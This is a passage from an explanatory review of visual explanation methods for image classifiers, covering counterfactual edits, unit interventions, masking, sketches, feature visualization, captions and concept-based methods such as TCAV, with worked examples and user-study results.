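The smallest change isn't always the clearest. Suppose another classifier uses both the breast and the leaves, with *f* = 5 − 4*u* − 3*v*, where *u* is how far the producer greys the breast and *v* is how far they brown the leaves. If *d* is the straight-line distance √(*u*² + *v*²), the shortest way to reach *f* = 0 is *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.6, a distance of 1. Greying the breast alone would require *u* = 1.25. The search therefore changes both features a little, and the viewer can't tell which one mattered.

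If *d* is instead the sum of the changes, it is 1.4 for the mixed edit and still 1.25 for greying the breast alone, so the search changes only the breast. Bender and colleagues penalize pixel changes in this way and also restore the original pixels wherever no change is needed. They argue that altering one feature clearly is better than combining faint changes to unrelated pixels, even if the total change is larger.

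Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer, has two other safeguards. A classifier's output can dip in places that don't reflect its broader behavior, and a search for the nearest change may find one of these dips. The method therefore trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient. It also looks for several counterfactuals and prevents later ones from repeating earlier changes. For example, if a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the second has to change something else.

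One of their examples is a classifier that separates blond people from others. One counterfactual darkens the hair, and another adds a beard. Few viewers would have suspected that a beard mattered, and they would not have found out if the search had stopped after the first counterfactual.

### What people learn from edited images

*Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) tested edited images as teaching material. Participants learned to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys, which look very similar, and to tell apart two kinds of simulated black hole.

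To turn a monarch into a viceroy, the method represents each image as an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content. It calculates

new embedding = original embedding + ω × (average viceroy − average monarch),

where ω sets the strength of the edit. A diffusion model then redraws the photograph from the new embedding. It starts from noise that it derived from the original, which preserves most of the pose and setting. The edited monarch gains the black line that crosses a viceroy's hindwing.

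Three groups of ten people each studied for three minutes. The first saw only labelled pictures of both classes. The other two spent one minute on those pictures and two on videos in which originals changed into edited versions. One of these groups saw edits made with DIFFusion, and the other saw edits from the best comparison method. Everyone then labelled 50 new pictures, where guessing would get 50 per cent right.

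| Study material | Butterflies | Black holes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures only | 61.6% | 78.6% |
| With edits from the comparison method | 62.8% | 77.2% |
| With edits from DIFFusion | 87.8% | 90.8% |

DIFFusion's advantage over labelled pictures alone was statistically significant for both butterflies (*p* = 0.004) and black holes (*p* = 0.016), although the groups were small and consisted of student volunteers. The comparison method's edits made no detectable difference, even though Chiquier and colleagues showed only edits that had changed the answer of a set of classifiers. The comparison method's butterflies lacked the line across the wing, so edits can change classifiers' answers without showing people anything they can use.

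This is better evidence for contrasts than the 2019 experiment, but as in the study by Mac Aodha and colleagues, participants were learning real categories rather than a classifier's rule. A producer could calculate the averages from images grouped by the classifier's own answers, but the experiment didn't test whether people would then discover what the classifier relies on.

### Turning a unit down and up

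Gu and colleagues apply the idea of a counterfactual to a single unit. Their method, RecSAEI, changes the unit's activation inside the network and redraws the photograph to show the effect. The networks they study, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, divide a photograph into 256 patches and describe each patch with 1,024 activations. The sparse autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 32 are active in a typical patch, and each feature is a unit. The method has four steps:

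1. Find the patches where the unit is most active. The method takes the smallest set that contains 80 per cent of its total activation, with at least four patches.
2. Change the activations of those patches in the direction that the autoencoder associates with the unit.
3. Run the rest of the network on the changed activations.
4. Turn the result back into a picture with a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct images from such activations.

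The formula for the second step is

*h*′ = *h* + (γ − 1) *z* *w*,

where *h* is the patch's original list of activations, *z* is the unit's activation there and *w* is the unit's direction. In this formula, γ is the factor that multiplies the unit's activation. A value of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the unit's contribution and 2 doubles it. For example, if a patch had only two activations, *h* = (5, 1), with *z* = 3 and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), then doubling the unit would give (6.8, 3.4) and removing it would give (3.2, −1.4).

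The formula adds only the difference that the unit makes. An autoencoder never rebuilds its input perfectly, so if we changed *z* and had the autoencoder rebuild the whole patch, its errors would appear in the picture along with the intended change.

Turning up the unit for pale tail feathers made the tail brighter and whiter. This change points to the whiteness of the tail, not its position or whether the bird is flying.

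### Predicting which image activates a unit more

Gu and colleagues tested these pictures with an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, as the reader. The model received two new photographs and an explanation of a unit, and had to choose the photograph that activated the unit more strongly. The photographs were similar overall, but one activated the unit less than 15 per cent as strongly as the other. Four image collections and two networks made eight settings. Each setting had 5,000 pairs of photographs, five for each of 1,000 units. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

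Some explanations were a sentence that the model had written about the top-activating images. Others showed those images, either with a coloured overlay or alongside low-activating photographs, reconstructions or both. NABirds and CUB contain photographs of birds, and Cars contains photographs of car models. All figures in the table are percentages of correct choices.

| Setting | Text | Top images | Top + reconstructions | Top + low | Top + low + reconstructions |
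|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
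| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Low-activating photographs helped in all eight settings, and more than reconstructions did in each one. Adding them to the top images raised accuracy by 5 points on average. Adding reconstructions as well raised it by another 1 point on average and helped in seven settings. Low-activating photographs are therefore the better first addition when time is short, and they don't require an image decoder.

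On ImageNet with DINOv3, adding reconstructions lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 per cent when the model otherwise saw only top images, and from 76.9 to 76.2 per cent when it also saw low-activating ones. If the pairs are independent, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the second fall could be chance, but the first probably isn't. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's broader categories make the task easier from the start, which explains why there was less to gain but not why accuracy fell. The reconstructions may have been worse. The autoencoder for this setting had a larger error than DINOv3's autoencoders for birds and cars, and Gu and colleagues describe the ImageNet autoencoders as less well optimised.

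Two smaller experiments, each with 200 units from NABirds and DINOv3, varied the presentation. One compared overlays with outlines for marking the top images, and produced the figures under "Marking the region". The reader was the AI model, not people as stated there. With reconstructions added, the advantage of overlays shrank from 3.6 points to 1.6.

The other experiment compared pictures with descriptions that the model had written from the same pictures.

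| Source of the explanation | Description | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Top + reconstructions | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Top + low | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| Top + low + reconstructions | 67.1% | 72.9% |

Adding reconstructions raised the score for the pictures in the last row by 3.5 points but did not raise the score for the description, perhaps because the extra detail did not fit in a single sentence. Scores from different experiments aren't comparable. Top images with overlays scored 66.3 per cent in the main experiment, 70.6 in the comparison of markers and 63.4 here, so a method could seem to gain or lose several points just because the baseline changed.

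It is uncertain how far these results apply to people. An AI model may detect differences that a person would miss, or miss a change that a person would see at once. Gu and colleagues also left out units with more than 20 per cent of their activation on the background, so the test would not have included a unit that responds to the leaves behind a robin, although viewers are especially likely to misread such a unit.

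### Units that describe the whole image

DINOv3 also keeps a summary of the whole image, and units in this summary are closer to the network's final answer than units in single patches. The decoder can't draw a picture from the summary, so Gu and colleagues look for patch units that influence the summary unit. They score each patch unit by

importance = Σ |*z* × *q*|,

where *z* is its activation in a patch, *q* is the summary unit's sensitivity to it there, and the sum runs over the selected patches. A patch unit that could have a strong influence but isn't active in the photograph gets a score of 0. This matters because, when they selected 128 patch units by sensitivity alone, 96 per cent were inactive throughout the selected patches.

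The method then changes the patches along a weighted combination of the most important units' directions. In one example, this gradually turned a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots. The patch units behind a single summary unit responded to different things, such as colour, shape and the presence of an object, so a viewer who saw only one patch unit would get a misleading idea of what the summary unit responds to.

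### When the contrast shows the wrong thing

A contrast is hard to interpret if the edit changes several features at once. Chiquier and colleagues edited photographs of squirreltail, a grass from dry places, to look like Canada wild rye, which grows in humid places. The edits changed the background more than the plant, because the average photographs of the two species differed in both and the method could not separate them. Such an edit can reveal a bias in the photo collection, but a viewer who expects a botanical difference may look for it in the plant.

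Sometimes the surprising change is the correct explanation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows two edits that change a classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". One makes the mouth smile, while the other leaves the mouth unchanged and makes a watermark more opaque. The study calls the second edit a false counterfactual because the mouth hasn't changed, but also treats it as a hint that the classifier relies on the watermark. If it does, the second picture is the faithful explanation, and the producer should mark the watermark because most viewers will look at the mouth.

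An unnatural edit can confuse viewers as well as the classifier. In one composite by Goyal and colleagues, the long legs of one bird replace the head of another. In another, the method correctly picks out the neck, but the poses don't line up and the picture looks wrong. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) reduces such mismatches by requiring the two regions to show the same body part. When an edit by RecSAEI looks unnatural, the intervention is usually too strong. It moves the activations outside the range found in the network's or decoder's training and changes the picture in many ways at once.

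An intervention can also fail to change the unit as intended. Gu and colleagues checked for this by feeding the redrawn pictures back into the network and measuring the unit again. The activation had moved in the intended direction in 87.0 per cent of cases for summary units, but in only 64.4 per cent for patch units. In the remaining cases, a picture labelled "turned up" would show the unit as active as before, or less active.

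A large increase in a unit's activation inside the network doesn't guarantee an increase when the redrawn picture is fed back in. When Gu and colleagues pushed the patches directly along the gradient of a summary unit, its activation rose by 342.5. After they redrew the picture and fed it back in, the activation was 18.5 lower than for an unedited reconstruction. An equally large push along the combined directions of 256 patch units raised the activation by 99.8 inside the network, and it was still 33.9 higher when the redrawn picture was fed back in. A producer can run the same check on every redrawn picture and discard those that change the unit's activation in the wrong direction. The comparison should use an unedited reconstruction, not the original photograph, because the decoder changes some details even without an edit.

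## Removing what distracts

When the producer uses a contrast, the leaves stay in both pictures and the viewer has to work out that they don't matter. The producer can also remove the leaves. Software may only blur the background, or it may keep nothing of the original photograph. In the table, each version of the robin picture keeps less of the photograph than the one above it.

| Version | What disappears | What the viewer can no longer judge |
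|---|---|---|
| Background blurred or masked | The detail of the leaves, or the leaves themselves | Whether the surroundings contributed |
| Crop of the breast | The rest of the picture, including the rest of the bird | Where the patch was, how large it was and what it belonged to |
| Drawing of the relevant lines | Colour and most texture | Whether the colour mattered |
| Image generated from noise | The photograph | What the feature looks like in a real picture |

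Removing more from a picture can also remove the feature it should show. A line drawing of a bird, for example, loses the colour of the breast, which the classifier may rely on. If the classifier relies on the bird's outline instead, the crop is useless and the drawing is a good choice.

### Hiding the rest of the photograph

Blurring preserves the general layout, so the viewer can still see that the red patch belongs to a bird on a branch. It also preserves rough colours, so a viewer who suspects that the classifier uses a green background will still see the same green in the blurred picture. A grey mask removes the green but leaves a red patch with a sharp edge, which the viewer may mistake for the outline of an object.

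A crop can separate features that nearly always appear together in photographs. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a unit that might respond to a dog's eye or to its whole face. Viewers can rarely tell which from full photographs, because a dog's eye usually appears with its face, but a crop can show the eye alone. If software then enlarges the crop to fill the screen, the viewer can't tell how big the eye was in the photograph, and a unit that responds to small eyes may not respond to one that fills the picture.

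The mask itself may also affect the classifier's score. The classifier was trained on whole photographs, and a robin's breast surrounded by black is unlike any of them. Suppose the score for "robin" is 9.0 for the whole photograph, 8.1 with a grey mask around the breast and 5.9 with a black one. The visible pixels are the same in both masked pictures, so the difference of 2.2 points comes from the mask's colour.

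In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) measured how much the fill used for hidden areas affects their explanation method, which ranks the parts of an image by importance. In one test, they start with a hidden image, reveal its pixels from most to least important, and average the probability of the class along the way, so a higher score is better. The score was 0.882 with the image's average colour as the fill, 0.875 with mid-grey, 0.822 with a blurred version of the image and 0.786 with black. They attributed the low score for black mainly to satellite photographs, where the black areas made pictures unlike those the classifier had learned from.

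Someone who masks a picture should therefore run it through the classifier with more than one fill for the masked area. The caption should also make clear whether the printed score is for the masked picture or the whole photograph.

### Naming an object from one shape

To choose what to leave visible, MorphoSHAP divides the image into connected light and dark regions, which can be nested, like a pupil inside an eye. It gives each region a size class and one of six shape labels, such as "circle" or "elongated". It then estimates each region's Shapley value, the average change in the class output when that region is added to different combinations of the others.

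Suppose there are only two regions, the breast and a leaf. The output for "robin" is 1 with both hidden, 6 with only the breast visible, 2 with only the leaf visible and 8 with both visible. The breast adds 5 on its own and 6 when the leaf is visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 5.5. The leaf adds 1 on its own and 2 when the breast is visible, so its value is 1.5.

The visible region follows an edge in the photograph instead of the squares of a grid. In a test on about 500 photographs of traffic signs, the method found the sign's shape and labelled it correctly in 74 per cent of cases. But the region still has colour and texture, and Prabhakaran and colleagues expect the method to do less well when a classifier relies on fine texture.

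In a user study comparing MorphoSHAP with three other methods, 43 people tried to name objects in ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they saw a heatmap beside a masked version and chose from four names or "Not sure". MorphoSHAP's masked version left its most important region visible. The other methods' versions left their most important pixels visible, up to the same area, so that no method showed more of the photograph. Participants then saw the whole photograph with its correct label and all four heatmaps, and picked the one or two that explained it best.

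| Method | Objects named correctly | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | Not reported |

ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP also use Shapley values but divide the image differently. Accuracy differed significantly between the four methods as a group (*p* < 0.01), but the paper doesn't test whether MorphoSHAP differs from any particular one. Participants were fastest with MorphoSHAP, at a median of 6.78 seconds, though the differences in time were not significant. These results call for some caution because the paper reports 976 answers, while 43 people with 20 photographs each would give 860.

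People preferred MorphoSHAP by a wide margin but named slightly more objects with Grad-CAM, so a preference for one kind of picture is poor evidence that viewers learn more from it. Naming the object is also an odd test of an explanation. If a classifier recognises robins by the foliage, a faithful mask shows leaves, and participants will fail to name the bird. They would do much better with a mask that shows the bird, even though it would misrepresent how the classifier works.

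### Drawing only the relevant lines

A sketch removes more than a mask, because it also simplifies what is left. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, developed a method that draws the lines that matter for a prediction. They mainly tested it on a network that sorts photographs of faces into six expressions: surprised, happy, neutral, sad, disgusted and angry. It works in four stages:

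1. **Predict concepts.** The network estimates which facial movements are present, such as a raised inner brow or a dropped jaw, and predicts the expression from these estimates. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck.
2. **Locate them.** Grad-CAM makes a heatmap for each movement. The method adds these maps together, weighted by how much each movement affects the predicted expression, and replaces negative totals with 0.
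3. **Place the first strokes.** Another network turns the photograph into a detailed line drawing that includes wrinkles and skin folds. The method fades the lines where the combined heatmap is low, then picks starting positions for 24 curved strokes, with a higher chance where the remaining lines are strong.
4. **Adjust the strokes.** Over 1,000 small steps, which take about 10 seconds, the method moves the strokes and changes their opacity to improve the sketch.

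For example, suppose a wrinkled nose has a weight of 0.6 for "disgusted" and a raised upper lip has a weight of 0.3. Beside the nose, where the two heatmaps have values of 0.9 and 0.2, the combined value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.60. On the forehead, where they have values of 0.1 and 0, it is 0.06. A line beside the nose is therefore ten times as likely to get a stroke as an equally dark line on the forehead.

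The last stage uses CLIP, a network that represents pictures and words as lists of numbers that can be compared. It minimises

*L* = −cos(sketch, photograph) − 0.1 cos(sketch, label) + 0.01 κ,

where cos measures the similarity of two lists and κ measures how sharply the strokes bend. The first term keeps the sketch close to the photograph, the second brings it closer to the word for the predicted expression, and the third favours smooth lines.

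The second term can favour a sketch that resembles the photograph less. Ignoring κ, a sketch with similarities of 0.80 to the photograph and 0.20 to the word "happy" gets −0.820. One with 0.79 and 0.35 gets −0.825, so the method would choose the second. Zhang and colleagues switch this term off for the last 30 per cent of the steps to encourage finer detail. By then it has already influenced the drawing, so a sketch may look happier than the face in the photograph.

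They call the sketch a rationalization and don't claim that it traces how the network reached its answer, since the drawing stages lie outside the original model. The concept predictions and heatmaps come from the original model, but the final lines also depend on the drawing network and on CLIP.

### What people saw in a thirtieth of a second

Zhang and colleagues tested how quickly people can read the sketches. They recruited 466 people online, and the 176 who passed a screening test on recognising expressions and facial movements and reading the different kinds of picture each completed 72 trials. In each trial, participants saw a cross for one second, random lines for a tenth of a second, a picture of a face for between 33.3 and 166.7 milliseconds, and then more random lines. They chose one of the six expressions and up to three facial movements.

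The picture could be the photograph, a Grad-CAM heatmap on its own, the photograph with unimportant areas masked, a simple outline of the facial features, a SketchXplain drawing, or a CLIPasso drawing. CLIPasso, the earlier sketching method that SketchXplain extends, is designed to capture what the photograph shows, regardless of which facial movements led to the prediction.

When shown pictures for 33.3 milliseconds, participants matched the network's label significantly more often with outlines and SketchXplain drawings than with photographs, perhaps because a photograph has too much detail to take in that quickly. With more time, photographs did best. SketchXplain generally did better than CLIPasso. Heatmaps did worst, and were the only pictures that didn't become easier to read with longer viewing. Masked photographs did better than heatmaps alone, which suggests that viewers need to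 see what is in the important region as well as where it is.

Sketches had a clearer advantage when participants had to pick out the facial movements. Above 33.3 milliseconds, SketchXplain did better than everything except the full photograph. Outlines were weaker for movements of the lower face, possibly because an outline shows little more than whether the mouth is open. Participants recognised movements around the mouth and nose more often than those around the eyes and brows, whatever type of picture they saw.

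Participants reported the expression that the picture conveyed, which Zhang and colleagues point out is different from predicting what the network would answer. The difference matters because a picture can be quick to read and contain nothing about why the classifier gave its answer. Software traces the outlines from the positions of the eyes, mouth and other features, without using the classifier's reasoning, yet they conveyed its label better than a photograph at the shortest duration. The advantage over photographs also applied only at a thirtieth of a second, and people who study an explanation normally have longer.

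Interviews with 19 other participants give some idea of what the sketches add and lose. One person noticed certain lines in a face only after seeing them drawn. Another missed the eyeballs and the direction of the gaze, and a third found the fainter strokes distracting. One participant thought a face looked surprised in the photograph but happy in the outline.

Zhang and colleagues also tried SketchXplain on photographs of skin lesions, with ten participants who had no clinical training. The network's concepts were four signs of melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a large diameter. Black lines can't show varied colour, and lesions are less familiar than faces, so the researchers drew the sketches over the photographs. Participants found the broken lines useful for judging borders, although one said the lines took longer to understand than a plain outline. Masking misled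 one participant, who mistook the uneven grey of a masked photograph for colour variation in the lesion, one of the signs of cancer they had learned to look for.

### Generating an image from nothing

Feature visualization removes the photograph altogether. It usually starts from random noise, which contains neither a bird nor leaves, and changes the pixels by gradient ascent:

1. Calculate the gradient, which here shows how the chosen unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
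2. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
3. Repeat this until the activation stops rising.

Each step replaces the image *x* with *x* + η ∂*a* / ∂*x*, where *a* is the activation and η sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed, unlike in training, which uses gradients to change them.

On its own, this tends to produce noisy pictures. Researchers therefore add constraints, known as regularization, and maximise

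*a*(*x*) − λ *R*(*x*),

where *R* is large for images with an unwanted property, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how strongly the constraint counts.

A two-pixel image is enough to show the problem with this approach. Let the brightness of each pixel lie between 0 and 1, and let the activation be *a* = 3*x*₁ − *x*₂, so the unit responds to a bright first pixel and a dark second one. From (0.5, 0.5), one step of gradient ascent with η = 0.1 leads to (0.8, 0.4) and raises the activation from 1 to 2. With no constraint beyond the brightness range, repeated steps end at (1, 0), the pattern the unit responds to most.

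We now add the constraint *R* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², which penalises a difference between the pixels. With λ = 5, the best image is (1, 0.9). The second pixel is almost as bright as the first, although its brightness lowers the activation. A viewer would conclude that the unit responds to two bright pixels.

The same trade-off appears in full-sized images. According to Mann, weak constraints produce surreal pictures with several partial, distorted versions of an object, which are hard to relate to real photographs. Strong constraints produce natural-looking pictures of one complete object, but they bring back features that merely accompany the intended one. For example, a strongly constrained image for a unit that responds to red breasts might show a whole robin, and the viewer would again have to work out which part matters.

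### Are generated images clearer than photographs?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that people learn more from photographs than from feature visualizations. Their result predates Mann's review and counts against her preference for feature visualizations over the other methods she covers.

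The participants saw reference images for one channel of the network Inception V1, either feature visualizations or photographs from ImageNet. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. One came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the choice as easy as possible. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

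| Reference images | Participants | Photographs | Feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that activate the channel strongly, nine weakly | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| The same, in a second experiment | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One that activates it strongly, in the second experiment | 23 | 73% | 64% |

Participants did better with photographs than with feature visualizations each time. In the first experiment, they were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Expertise made no significant difference, nor did using channels that other researchers had picked for their clear visualizations. The size of the gap is uncertain, because participants scored ten points lower with feature visualizations in the second experiment than in the first, even though the images were arranged the same way.

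This task may favour photographs because participants can rely on incidental features that usually accompany the intended one. If a channel responds to red breasts and its top photographs all show robins among leaves, a participant can correctly choose the new photograph with leaves without having noticed the breast. Borowski and colleagues consider a related objection, that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. They reply that explanations are mainly supposed to show how a network handles real images, which is reasonable but doesn't establish that participants identified the feature.

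Zimmermann and colleagues then designed a harder test that separates features within one photograph. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of each with a square, 90 pixels wide, in the average colour of the pixels underneath. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it lowered it least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If the photograph showed a robin, for example, knowing that the channel responds to pictures of robins wouldn't help, since both copies show the same bird, but knowing that it responds to the breast would.

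The experiment involved 323 people online and two of the researchers. Each online participant saw one kind of reference image, or none. Those who saw none were right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw feature visualizations were right 67 per cent of the time. The figure was between 66 and 67 per cent for those who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualizations, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. The two researchers, who knew the task well, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants.

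So feature visualizations were no longer at a disadvantage, but they weren't better either. Blurring the distractions in photographs didn't help, although this kind of cue should make the important patch obvious. A person could get 63 per cent right without any references by choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden, and the references added only about four percentage points to that. Some channels, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, were much easier than others. A square of fixed size may also cover only part of the important feature, which limits how well anyone can do.

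These results count against Mann's ranking, but they don't refute it. Both experiments tested one visualization method on channels inside one network, while Mann recommends visualizing the class output when the question is why images belong to a class. Participants in the experiments didn't have to learn what the network classifies as a robin, for example. Her argument that fewer incidental features make a picture easier to read is still plausible. But generated images also look strange, and some of Borowski and colleagues' participants found them exhausting to interpret. The difficulty of matching an unfamiliar picture to a real photograph may cancel out whatever viewers gain from the missing clutter.

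Later research has given little reason to revise this. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) adapted the earlier task to work with any model, and summarizes the two experiments as showing that feature visualizations help, but no more than strongly activating photographs do. By then, researchers had extended the technique to newer networks and tried to make its images look more natural. The networks manipulated by Geirhos and colleagues raised a separate concern that a clear visualization may still show the wrong thing. For now, it is safer to use feature visualizations alongside photographs than in place of them.

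### Features that no picture can leave out

Some incidental features cannot be removed. A robin drawn in black lines on white paper still has a size and faces in some direction. A viewer could also take it for a picture of a white bird because, as Mann notes, nobody can draw a colourless shape that looks different from a white one.

She discusses an objection that makes this more serious. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2018) argues that deep networks learn abstract representations of a class, which leave out differences in size, pose, location and rotation. Every picture of a robin shows it in some pose, so if the classifier's representation of a robin leaves out pose, it seems impossible for a picture to exemplify what the network has learned.

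Mann accepts that any picture of an abstract representation will be inaccurate, but she replies that a picture can exemplify an abstract feature without showing it in isolation. The viewer can disregard the direction of a drawn beak, for example, if she has a cue to do so. Ornithologists have the same problem and manage well enough using particular birds as examples. Mann adds that people may find an abstract feature hard to grasp until they see a concrete case of it.

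The viewer has to know what to disregard. She can't tell from a single drawing of a robin facing left that the direction doesn't matter, but drawings of the same robin facing left and right, with the same label, make it fairly clear. Varying the size of the robin can show that size doesn't matter either, and the same works for colour if the classifier ignores it.

A classifier may respond to a bird's pose, size or position in the photograph, even though people ignore them. The producer of the explanation can test this by mirroring the photograph, enlarging the bird or moving it to a corner, and comparing the scores. If the score for "robin" falls sharply when the bird faces the other way, the explanation has to show the pose too.

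## Naming the feature in words

With a caption, the producer can tell the viewer that the robin's pose makes no difference, without drawing the bird twice. A caption can also specify whether the feature is the breast's colour ("reddish breast") or its pattern ("streaked breast"), whereas an outline round the breast would be the same for both.

### What a marked region cannot express

*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) lists three kinds of information that highlighting conveys poorly or not at all: the value of a feature, relations between parts, and the absence of something. As an example of the first, a mark near an eye doesn't show whether the eye matters because it is wide open or because the lid is tight. Alternatives, where either of two features is enough, are also hard to show by highlighting. The table gives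 an invented example of each for a bird.

| Information | Caption | What marks alone might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "The breast is reddish" | The breast matters in some way |
| Relation | "The red patch is below the beak" | Both parts matter, wherever they are |
| Absence | "The wing has no white bar" | Something on the wing matters |
| Alternative | "The breast or the face is red" | Both parts have to be red |

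A verbal explanation also needs marks on the image, since a viewer who reads "the red patch is below the beak" still has to find the patch. Rabold and colleagues recommend using words and marks together. In their illustration, a house has three windows side by side and a tower has three windows on top of each other. The marks show which windows are meant, and the words describe how they are arranged.

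### Learning a rule by swapping parts

Rabold and colleagues also developed a way to find such relations. It combines Aleph, a program that learns logical rules from examples, with LIME, a method that hides random patches of an image and estimates from the classifier's answers how much each patch matters. Their method has four steps:

1. Use LIME to pick the few most important patches.
2. Record the colour of each patch and the relations between them, such as "left of" or "on".
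3. For each relation, swap the two patches and run the classifier on the new image. If its score for the class is at least 0.8, the image counts as a positive example, and otherwise as a negative one.
4. Have Aleph find a rule that fits the positive examples and excludes the negative ones.

The method was tested on simple pictures of coloured squares. When a network had learned to recognise a green square to the left of a blue one, the method produced exactly that rule from seven examples.

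It did less well with towers. A tower had a blue square at the bottom, a green or cyan square directly on it, and the remaining square on top. With three patches, the rule only required the cyan square to be on top of some other square, and this rule was right for 9 of the 11 examples. With four patches, the rule was that a cyan square is above a blue one. Every tower satisfies both rules, but so do many pictures that aren't towers. For example, a viewer using the second rule would accept a cyan square well above a blue one, with no green square between or on top of them.

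These rules at least come from the classifier's outputs on altered images. As Rabold and colleagues acknowledge, the swaps are hard to apply to photographs because real parts have irregular outlines. Swapping a robin's breast with a leaf would produce an image unlike any the classifier was trained on.

### Concepts that a person supplies

TCAV works with ordinary photographs, but someone has to propose the concept first. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines a concept by a set of example images. To test "red", the person producing the explanation collects pictures of red things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. A simple classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept's direction is at right angles to this boundary and points towards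 the activations from the red pictures.

The next step measures how the class output would respond to a tiny move in that direction. This is the directional derivative,

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*,

where *f*(*x*) is the layer's list of activations for image *x*, *h* turns those activations into the class output, and *v* is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive.

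Suppose the layer has only two activations and the direction for "red" is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows four robin photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the "robin" output | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 |
| 2 | (3, 0.5) | 2.2 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |

*S* is positive for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score counts only signs, so the weak effect in the first photograph counts as much as the strong one in the second. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that redness accounts for 75 per cent of the classification.

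Even a random set of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of a network, "dotted" scored highly for zebras, but this test eliminated it. In the layers whose scores passed, "striped" was always the most important of the textures they compared.

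They also ran an experiment in which they knew roughly what the right answer was. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on them, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how far each had relied on the caption instead of the object. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They correctly identified the more important one only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The comparison is a little unfair to heatmaps, because nobody tested whether people would read the TCAV scores correctly. But a score labelled "caption" leaves much less to interpret than a heatmap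 does.

Naming a concept also lets an expert disagree with how a network uses it. One of the networks graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm typical of more serious disease was influencing the network's "mild" grade, and a doctor said she would like to tell the model to give it less weight.

The producer's word for a direction is only as accurate as the example pictures used to define it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The direction evidently represented suits or ties, along with whatever else the photographs of CEOs had in common. If the pictures for "red" are mostly of red birds, the direction may partly represent "bird".

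### Naming what a method has found

Other methods find candidate concepts first and leave the naming until later. ACE, described by Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. To name a group, someone has to look at its segments and decide what they have in common. This person has the same problem as the viewer of an unlabelled row of robins. If she mistakes a group of leaves for a group of wings, her label will mislead readers.

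Measuring which aspect of a picture matters to the classifier can remove some of the guesswork from naming a feature. In *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, Nauta and colleagues (2021) do this for networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned prototypes. They change the photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, texture or shape, one at a time, and measure how much each change reduces its similarity to the prototype.

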